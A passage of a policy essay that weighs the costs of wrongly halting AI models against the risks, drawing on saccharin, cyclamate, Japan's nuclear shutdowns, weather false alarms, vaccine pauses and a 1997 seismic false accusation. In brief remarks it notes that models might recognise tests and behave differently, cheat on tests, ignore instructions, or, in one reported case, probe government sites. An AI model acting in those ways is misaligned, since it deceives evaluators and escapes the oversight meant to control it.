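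Michael Jacobson, who ran the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, called the delisting a serious mistake. He argued that saccharin had caused tumours in other organs in animals, including the lungs, ovaries and uterus, and that it made other carcinogens more potent. He also cited the National Cancer Institute's human study. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* reported his group's warning that it could take 40 years to tell whether saccharin causes cancer in people.

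IARC's review of the animal studies did not support the claim about other organs, because it found no reproducible increase in tumours outside the bladder. That claim would have been the most damaging, since the precipitate could not explain a tumour in the lung. The claim about other carcinogens is correct for rats' bladders, but the ammonium chloride experiment suggests that the precipitate is responsible for that effect too.

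The point about doses is weaker than it looks, because the popular figure of ten thousand cans of diet soda was about ten times too high. A child would still need to drink hundreds of cans a day to match the dose given to the rats that got tumours.

The dissenters had a stronger case about the remaining uncertainty. Nobody had checked whether the precipitate forms in people, and the human studies could not exclude a small risk to heavy users. The dissenters disagreed with the majority partly about the facts and partly about the burden of proof. If a substance should stay on the list until someone shows that it is harmless, they were right to vote as they did. But the NTP's category was for substances "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer, and by 2000 the main reason to expect this of saccharin no longer held.

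### Cyclamate, which never came back

Cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, had a different outcome. The US government began removing it from the market in 1969 because of a study in which rats ate a 10:1 mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. Among rats at the highest dose that survived at least 49 weeks, 9 of 25 males and 3 of 35 females developed bladder cancer, compared with none of the controls.

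Saccharin probably did not cause the cancer, because the highest dose of the mixture contained only about 230 mg of saccharin per kilogram, less than half the amount in the 1% diet that later caused almost no cancer.

Other researchers failed to reproduce the result. IARC describes three later rat studies of the same ten-to-one mixture at similar doses, which found one bladder tumour in total, which was benign. In 1984 the FDA's cancer committee concluded that the evidence did not show that cyclamate causes cancer. A National Academy of Sciences committee broadly agreed the next year, although it worried that cyclamate might strengthen the effect of other carcinogens. The ban stayed in force despite these conclusions.

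One reason may be that nobody had explained the original tumours as convincingly as researchers later explained saccharin's. None of the suspected causes fits well. From week 79 of the two-year experiment, the researchers gave some of the rats cyclohexylamine, which the body can make from cyclamate, but seven of the twelve rats with cancer never received it. Only two of the twelve had bladder stones, and only one had a bladder parasite known to affect these experiments.

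The default probably mattered more. Congress had kept saccharin on sale, so people who wanted to restrict it had to make the case for doing so. Cyclamate was already off the market, and its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, had to persuade the FDA that it was safe. The FDA turned down Abbott's first petition in 1980. Weak evidence of harm was enough to keep cyclamate off the market but would not have been enough to remove saccharin from it. The same could happen to a halted AI model if the rules require its developer to prove that it is safe and do not require anyone to renew the finding. (Lawyers have developed tests for when new evidence should reopen a decision, but such tests only help if somebody is entitled to use them.)

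### Where the comparison with AI fails

Saccharin is the same substance in every test, so researchers could study it for 20 years and apply what they learned to the saccharin on sale at the end. An AI developer can preserve a halted model, but better tools may make that model more capable, and within a year or two the company will probably care more about its successor. Unlike saccharin, a model might also recognise a test and behave differently.

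The gap between the test and the real world is also more stable for saccharin than for AI. Human urine will not become more like rat urine, so a good explanation of why the rat result does not apply to people should continue to hold. For AI, the gap can narrow with each new model, as it may have when newer models stopped giving some of the bad advice seen in the laboratory trial.

The biggest difference from a halted AI model is that saccharin stayed on sale in the United States. Americans were still using about 4,500 tonnes a year in 1995, including industrial uses. The finding did hurt saccharin's makers, since cancer worries helped a rival sweetener, aspartame, take over much of the market after 1981. But a wrongful listing with a warning label did far less harm than a wrongful ban would have, so regulators could wait for a full explanation. Continued use also let researchers study people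 who consumed saccharin. A model whose release has been halted generates no such evidence, and its developer could not wait two decades for an answer.

Canada's response is a closer parallel to a halt. After the rat studies, Canada banned saccharin from food and drinks but still allowed it as a table-top sweetener, and it lifted the ban only many years later. This partial halt kept saccharin available to its most deliberate users. The equivalent for an AI model would be to stop general release but let a small number of approved customers continue, which would also provide some evidence about real use. This would be much riskier with a dangerous model than with a sweetener. If saccharin had been harmful, allowing table-top use would have hurt mainly the people who chose it, whereas a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly harm people who had never used the model.

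## Estimates of what a wrongful halt costs

To apply the lifting rule, an authority needs an estimate of H, the loss from halting a model that lacks the capability. No company or government has published such an estimate for a real halt, but public data allow rough estimates of some parts of H.

A halt on training leaves the developer paying for computers and staff that can't do their planned work. A halt on release costs the developer revenue, cuts off its users, and takes a tool away from people who defend computer systems. Either kind can delay benefits such as new medicines and let rivals catch up. Users, patients and the owners of poorly defended systems bear most of the losses that don't fall on the developer. A company will weigh its own losses most heavily, and a regulator may hardly count the company's losses at all.

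Some of the developer's losses are gains for someone else. If a customer moves to a rival, the rival makes the sale instead, so an authority adding up losses to society should leave out most of that sale's value.

### The 18-day Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that the phrase "material revenue losses" in the company's share prospectus refers to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, not to the June withdrawal. Anthropic warned that the June order could harm its reputation and that similar orders could follow, but gave no figure.

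Other data give a rough idea. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, which is consistent with the first-half total of $16.3 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, on its customers' spending on Anthropic models in July. Fable came third, behind a model with 8.3%. If Fable would have earned 8.3% of Anthropic's revenue in June too, the suspension cost

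18 days × $127 million × 0.083 ≈ $190 million

This estimate is probably too high, because many customers kept paying and used Opus 4.8 instead. But demand may have been unusually strong just after the launch, and the estimate leaves out Mythos 5.

Anthropic offered prorated refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 and cancelled by June 20, according to a Forbes report cited by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Many users who had paid $220 could get only half of it back, according to 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026).

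Losses to users are harder to estimate, and Anthropic has not published the number of people it cut off. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research lost access overnight. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so their loss was the difference between those and Fable 5. Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order. The partners using Mythos 5 for defence lost it for at least two weeks, but nobody seems to have estimated how many software flaws went unfixed as a result.

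A contract that tracks the expected price of Anthropic's shares fell 3.7% the next day, according to LCX. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that would be a loss of $37 billion, nearly 200 times the revenue estimate above. But traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, so the price is weak evidence of what large investors thought.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the government's halt order. The central forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance of a share listing by then fell from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic estimate of the company's value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the government lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about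 four weeks earlier than the central forecast. These are one forecaster's numbers, but they suggest that most of the financial harm from a short halt disappears when it ends. The remaining harm comes from investors knowing that the government can switch off the company's best product.

Rivals may have gained a little market share. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of China's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7% in the same period. Gordon (2026) had suggested in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order would help Chinese developers. But a new GLM model also came out that month, so GLM's share might have grown anyway.

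A halt can also affect companies it does not cover. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. If he was right, the losses from a wrongful halt include delays to models that no one claimed had crossed a threshold.

### The Astra delay

OpenAI's suspicion about Astra was correct, but the 27-day delay to the model's release still gives an idea of how long a false alarm would hold up a release.

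OpenAI has not published an estimate. A report quoted by Willison put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date, and linked the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6. The rise is equivalent to about $28 million in extra revenue a day. If Astra had the same effect from its first day on sale, a 27-day delay would have postponed about $770 million of revenue.

The true loss was probably much smaller. Sales build up gradually, and OpenAI did not have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. A week after the launch, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of demand for Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

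Later interruptions over models' behaviour do not belong in this total. They include the September training pause (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*) and the delay of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

### A day of idle training

The price of computing gives an upper estimate of the cost of halting training. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for data centres drawing 4.5 gigawatts. The calculation below applies that price to a one-gigawatt training cluster. The cluster size and staff figures are assumptions.

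| Item | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $300 billion / (4.5 gigawatts × 5 years × 365 days) | $36.5 million |
| Staff | 1,000 people × $1 million a year / 365 days | $2.7 million |
| Total | | $39 million |

As a check, a gigawatt can run about 500,000 advanced chips if each needs two kilowatts, including cooling. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour, a typical price in 2025, would cost $36 million a day. Newer contracts may have different prices, which would change the total in proportion.

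If the chips sat completely idle for two weeks, the loss at this rate would be about $550 million. But the company could use them for other work while one model's training was halted, and in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it was turning customers away. If the other work were worth 80% as much as the training, the loss would fall to about $8 million a day, or $110 million for two weeks.

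Testing costs far less than a halt. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, as much as a completely idle cluster costs in 70 minutes. A company facing a halt should therefore be willing to spend heavily on anything that speeds up a good retest, such as having several independent teams work at once.

These estimates put the developer's loss from a halt of two to four weeks at very roughly $100 million to $800 million. As an example, suppose H is $200 million and an attack would cause $100 billion in damage, the lower end of what OpenAI calls severe harm. If lifting the halt on a dangerous model were certain to lead to an attack, the company should keep the halt whenever the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 0.2%. If the chance of an attack were only 1%, R would be $1 billion and the cut-off would be 17%. The chance that someone uses the capability therefore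 affects the decision far more than the exact cost of idle chips.

### Economists on delaying AI

The largest possible loss is a delay to the benefits of AI for everyone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares these benefits with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society can switch AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. It should continue as long as

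g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% annual risk of extinction, the gain of 10% exceeds the loss of 6% and society should continue. At a 2% annual risk, the loss is 12% and society should stop immediately.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have less need for more consumption and more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the results are:

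| γ | Years before society should stop | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% |

Economists commonly use values of γ in this range, but choosing 2 instead of 1 changes the answer from decades to a few years. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer, because lives are then at stake whether AI development continues or halts.

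Jones's model is about stopping all AI, whereas most halts would only delay it. The loss from a delay depends mainly on how fast AI would have raised output. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year. If an 18-day halt set all AI progress back by 18 days, the annual loss until progress caught up would be about $1 billion under Acemoglu's estimate and about $150 billion under Jones's 10% growth. Acemoglu's figure is probably too low because it predates models that can work unaided for hours, but no large rich country has ever sustained 10% annual growth. A halt on one model while its rivals continue would delay overall progress by much less than 18 days.

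*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology whose dangers become clearer as people use it. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because society has more to lose if it proves dangerous. Like the earlier argument about irreversible choices, this supports a halt only while someone is using the halt to learn more about the dangers.

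Jones also calculates, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of about 0.3%. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is at least that large, and that a halt would greatly reduce it, should be willing to give up a similar share of output. But halting a harmless model does not reduce the risk, so this argument supports accepting some false alarms but does not justify continuing a halt after testers have shown that it was based on one.

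### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdowns

Precaution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors and replaced their output mostly with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, examines the effects of higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown. It appeared in a journal in 2021 as *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the researchers compared places with large and small increases. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011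 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. Those cities have 28% of the population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

They compared their estimate with 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around the plant and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. But the shutdown could not undo the Fukushima accident, so the relevant comparison is with future accidents that it might have prevented. If the national estimate is right, the shutdown would have had to prevent nearly four accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, but a worse accident near a large city could have killed many more people. The evacuation was also a precaution, so most of those 1,232 deaths are further evidence that precautions can kill.

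Another objection is that other things changed at the same time. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the government's campaigns to save electricity increased deaths, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. This supports the general conclusion but makes it harder to say how many deaths were due to prices alone. The government could also have prevented some deaths by helping people pay for heating while the reactors stayed off. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

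News reports did not identify the people who died in cold homes as victims of the shutdown, and researchers found the deaths only by comparing statistics years later. A wrongful AI halt could also have victims who go unnoticed, such as patients who would have lived if a treatment had arrived a few months earlier. An authority that counts only visible complaints would miss them. The comparison is weaker for a halt on a single model, because its users can usually go back to a slightly older one, while people in cold homes have few good substitutes for heating.

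### The dispute over stopping

Ground lost to rivals is the most disputed part of H. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against a general stop: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He does want to slow down, and argued in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. He believes coordination could provide this time without giving up the US lead.

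The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

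Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. The United States may be able to pause alone for a year or two, but if the research takes ten years, only a deal with China can provide the time. Nobody has tried a US pause, and it is unclear whether one would bring China to an agreement or just help it catch up. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but he also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. Lifland's plan therefore looks unlikely to be adopted soon, though that does not show it would fail if tried.

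Their views imply very different values of H. On Amodei's view, a long wrongful halt also risks letting an authoritarian state take the lead, which increases H. On Lifland's view, delaying AI in general is useful, so if a wrongful halt covered everyone, H could be zero or even negative. The halt would then never meet the lifting rule, however harmless the model turned out to be. People who hold this view should argue openly for a general pause. A pause based on a false finding loses its justification once someone disproves the finding, and its defenders will find it harder to win support for another.

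How much a halt delays progress also depends on what it covers. Lifland reports estimates from a model his group uses to forecast AI progress. If a company delays one large pretraining run by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If companies could not use new models for AI research for 60 to 90 days, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two months. A wrongful halt on a single pretraining run may therefore delay progress very little, which also means that a justified one would do little to delay dangerous capabilities.

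### Halts that bind one company or all of them

A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals, who may build the same capability anyway. Anthropic has made this argument. According to a summary from Fudan University, it considers a pause by a single laboratory much less useful than a coordinated one, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow frontier AI development alone. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the prospectus also warns that competitors in less regulated countries could grow faster if Western rules tighten.

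A wrongful halt harms each company less if it binds every developer in an agreement, because they fall behind only those outside it. But it harms the public more, because users have fewer alternatives. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could switch to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, whereas a halt on all the most capable models would leave them with only weaker ones.

A halt that binds only one party also gives its rivals a reason to make false accusations. Suppose a rival would gain $50 million from a competitor's halt, and a weak accusation has a 5% chance of causing one. The accusation is then worth $2.5 million to the rival on average. A penalty of about $2.6 million for false reports would remove the incentive, but would also discourage honest people from reporting a danger they were unsure about. The stakes would be much higher between countries, since the country that is behind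 would gain most from a halt on the leader.

The June order shows how much influence another company can have. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about his researchers' report, according to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by SiliconANGLE. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith. The bypass was real, and Amazon had a lot to lose as a major investor in Anthropic. But a competitor with no stake in Anthropic could make the same call, and an official would have only days to decide whether to believe it.

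Making a halt binding on every developer removes the reward for a false accusation, but a developer that discovers a real danger in a competitor's model may then stay silent, because reporting it would also stop its own work. One compromise is to require a halt for any model that fails the same test. A company could then accuse a competitor without automatically stopping itself, but it would have reason to avoid relying on a weak test, since its own model might also fail.

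Fear of falling behind can also end a halt before anyone has settled the facts. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that several outlets thought this fear had influenced the government's decision to lift the June order, though officials did not confirm it. If one country's developers lose more the longer a halt lasts, an authority will face growing pressure to lift it whether or not the finding was correct.

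### Using the time

Supporters of halts reply that the time is not wasted if safety work continues. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused its frontier training in August. Companies can also reassign staff quickly. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by transferring them from other teams.

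Amodei thinks this argument was weak in 2023, when models were too limited to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and is much stronger now that models show many of the problems researchers need to study. That seems right, and it applies even when the finding behind the halt is false. A model that cannot break into a hardened network may still cheat on tests or ignore instructions, and researchers can learn from that behaviour.

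A company could assign the same people and computers to safety research without a wrongful halt, so only research that would not otherwise have happened offsets the loss. If that research is worth 60% as much as the halted training, the loss on the idle cluster falls from $39 million a day to about $16 million. The research does not reduce the losses to users who have lost access or patients waiting for a treatment, which continue until the halt ends.

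## Evidence on whether reversals damage credibility

An authority that suspects it has halted a harmless model may hesitate to say so, for fear that people will take its next warning less seriously. If that fear is justified, the rule for lifting halts should account for the lost credibility. If withdrawing a finding about a harmless model loses the authority K in credibility, the cut-off for keeping the halt falls from H/(H + R) to (H − K)/(H − K + R). When R is 5H and K is a fifth of H, the cut-off falls only slightly, from 16.7% to 13.8%. But if K were as large as H, lifting a halt would never be worthwhile.

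Nobody seems to have measured K for an AI threshold finding. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings, vaccines, scientists' reputations and arms control.

### False alarms in weather warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in places where false alarms are common. The study used casualties from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

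The effects are large, but the study did not measure whether people had stopped believing the warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the controls missed.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to a different conclusion after surveying 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Participants thought about 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. People in counties with more false alarms did not perceive more of them, and were no less likely to report having taken shelter or other precautions. However, the surveys relied on self-reported behavior, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, so there was less variation in false-alarm rates from which to detect an effect.

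LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided both problems with a laboratory experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salt. LeClerc (2014) gives the full results in his doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*:

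| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, because participants chose what it recommended no more often than people who never saw it would have by chance.

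At these prices, the lifting rule gives a cut-off of 20%. Even with that ideal cut-off, 29 of a computer's 45 warnings were wrong. Sound precautionary findings likewise often concern harmless models.

The overcautious computer lost some influence. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn describing this as the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in a controlled weather experiment, though a moderate one. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Both readings have some basis, since compliance was lower when the computer warned on nearly every night, but raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% made no significant difference.

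Telling people the probability of a freeze worked better than issuing fewer warnings. At the 20% cut-off, giving the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Even a rough probability in OpenAI's August announcement about Astra would have made a later reversal easier to explain, because a warning of a 20% chance does not look foolish if there turns out to be no danger.

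A larger experiment found a small effect. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) asked 2,000 UK residents how much they would pay for protection against extreme seasons. Over nine rounds, one group had an extremely bad run of forecasts, with false alarms in 48% of seasons, compared with 13% for the control group. When both groups then received a warning, the first offered 305 points on average and the control group 330, a difference of 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

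A single, conspicuous mistake is a closer comparison with a mistaken AI finding. On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system issued its first public alert, to over a million people, after mistaking a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted shortly afterwards, including some outside the alert area. Most were still motivated to follow earthquake guidance and wanted to receive warnings, although they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts.

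Missing a real danger may damage an authority's reputation more than raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes a 1976 volcanic evacuation that later observers judged justified, although no eruption followed. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of authorities who failed to warn people before the 2014 Ontake and 2019 Whakaari eruptions. These are a few selected cases, but they suggest that wrongly lifting a halt would damage an AI authority's credibility more than wrongly imposing one.

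### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other European countries paused the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Most resumed within weeks. Between late February and mid-March, YouGov surveys found that the share of people who considered the vaccine safe fell from 59% to 38% in Spain and from 54% to 36% in Italy. In Britain, which did not pause, 77% still considered it safe.

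The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13, after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients, and lifted the pause ten days later. In YouGov's US polling, the share of people who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% before the announcement to 37% after. The loss of confidence seems to have been mostly limited to that vaccine. In a survey later that month by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% were confident it was safe, compared with 69% for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

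YouGov collected these figures before the pauses ended, so they measure how people reacted to the alarm, not to its withdrawal. People often cite them anyway as evidence that reversals destroy trust.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the pause from that of the clots, because people heard about both at once. The British figure suggests that pausing lowered confidence further, but Britons already had more confidence in the vaccine, and it was developed in Oxford. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reports two experiments on electromagnetic fields that come closer to isolating the effect of a precaution. In the first, people who read about precautionary measures felt more threatened than people who did not. In the second, the precaution significantly lowered trust in health protection but did not significantly change how threatened people felt. So some of the lost confidence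 in 2021 may have come from the decision to pause, regardless of what was later learned about the clots.

The clotting risk was also real. Regulators resumed vaccination with new warnings or age limits because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. This resembles remedying a problem more than correcting a false positive, so the surveys provide very little evidence about what happens when an authority admits there was no danger.

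### How people judge scientists who admit a mistake

Researchers have studied admissions of error more directly in cases where others repeated a scientist's study and did not get the same result. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. Participants' opinions of a scientist depended more on how the scientist worked and responded to the new evidence than on whether the original result was true.

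Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, collected data from 281 published scientists. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would harm a person's reputation, and admitting the error did less harm than not admitting it. If officials make the same mistake, they will be too reluctant to withdraw findings.

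Both studies used surveys and imagined cases, and a scientist's mistake seldom costs anyone hundreds of millions of dollars, as a mistaken halt could. Later work on repeated errors is less encouraging. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) found that learning how often psychology studies fail to replicate lowered people's trust in the field, and that explanations and news of reforms did not significantly restore it. People may therefore forgive an authority for one honest correction but not for a long series.

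### The 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. Less than a year earlier, Russia and the United States had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Clinton was about to ask the Senate to ratify it. US satellites had also detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at the site. Russia said it was working on experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty allows.

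van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998) explain the mistake that followed in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*. Earthquakes and explosions both send out fast compressional waves and slower shear waves. The delay between them shows how far away the source is, at about 8 km per second of delay. By coincidence, the tremor and the test site were almost the same distance from a Finnish station that US analysts used, so the delay matched that of a 1990 Soviet nuclear test. The analysts had left out other stations that would have exposed the coincidence.

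Richards and Kim (1997) report in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that the delay at another Finnish station was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 explosion. This was clear evidence that the tremor had not come from the test site. Its shear waves were also relatively strong, as is typical of earthquakes.

The timeline below draws on van der Vink and colleagues, Smith's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (1997), and Sykes's *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (1997).

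| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 18 | A classified CIA alert says that Russia probably conducted a nuclear test |
| August 20 | The US government protests to Russia |
| August 21 | A leading Norwegian seismologist tells the Pentagon that the tremor was at sea, at least 100 km from the test site |
| August 28 | The Washington Times reports that US officials suspect a nuclear test |
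| September 4 | A classified US Air Force study places the tremor offshore, about 130 km from the site |
| Late September | Clinton sends the treaty to the Senate while officials still call the tremor unresolved |
| November 4 | The CIA says that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear |

The correction came 75 days after the Norwegian message. CIA director George Tenet had asked four experts, including a former deputy director of the agency, to review the evidence. The CIA marked its statement on their conclusions "for use in response to query", so it was meant for answering questions, not as a public apology. The agency admitted no mistake and said experts could not be certain whether the tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) points out that many respected seismologists disagreed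 and had concluded that it was an earthquake.

Sykes, a seismologist who had long worked on test-ban monitoring, thought officials found it hard to call the accusation false once it had gone up the chain of command. Richards and Kim described the same problem in October. If officials accepted that the tremor was an earthquake, critics would ask why they had taken so long, a question that became more embarrassing with every week of delay. If officials did not accept it, critics would ask for evidence.

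Treaty opponents presented the false accusation as proof that nobody could verify the treaty, while supporters concluded the opposite because public instruments had located a very small tremor and identified it correctly. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* argued that the monitoring system had passed the test. Keeny, in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake*, warned that failing to acknowledge the earthquake would itself cast doubt on verification and on Russia's good faith. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the accusations were connected with the Senate debate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIAN NUCLEAR TEST ON NOVAYA ZEMLYA*.

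The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, 1999, in a vote largely along party lines (International Information Programs, *Congressional Report*, 1999). Senators had many other objections, so it would be wrong to blame the 1997 mistake for the rejection. According to an article published by the Federation of American Scientists, a newspaper report from that same month was among the most damaging to ratification. The newspaper reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough, and that Russia might have carried out two nuclear explosions in September.

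Sykes warned that the United States risked "crying wolf too many times". By his count, defence officials had treated four of the five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 as suspicious or ambiguous. Yet in 1999 a new CIA suspicion about the same site still carried great weight in Washington. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one reversal makes people ignore the next warning. It does not prove that the CIA's credibility was undamaged, because people who already distrusted the treaty had reason to believe the new suspicion.

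### Reactions to AI warnings

There is very little direct evidence about AI. No published survey seems to have asked the same people, before and after the government lifted the Fable 5 order, how seriously they would take another order. Even such a survey could not have measured the effect of admitting a mistake, because the government never called its order a mistake. The recovery in investors' expectations shows confidence in Anthropic's product rather than in the government's warnings.

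OpenAI's record is a weak test of whether reversals damage credibility, because people could rely on evidence from outside the company. Outside testers took the August warning about Astra seriously enough to examine the model, although the reported lowering of GPT-5's biology rating had become public two weeks earlier. Mathematicians accepted OpenAI's next result on an Erdős problem after checking it, despite the earlier withdrawn claim. An authority that publishes only its conclusion has more to lose from a reversal, because others have only its reputation to rely on.

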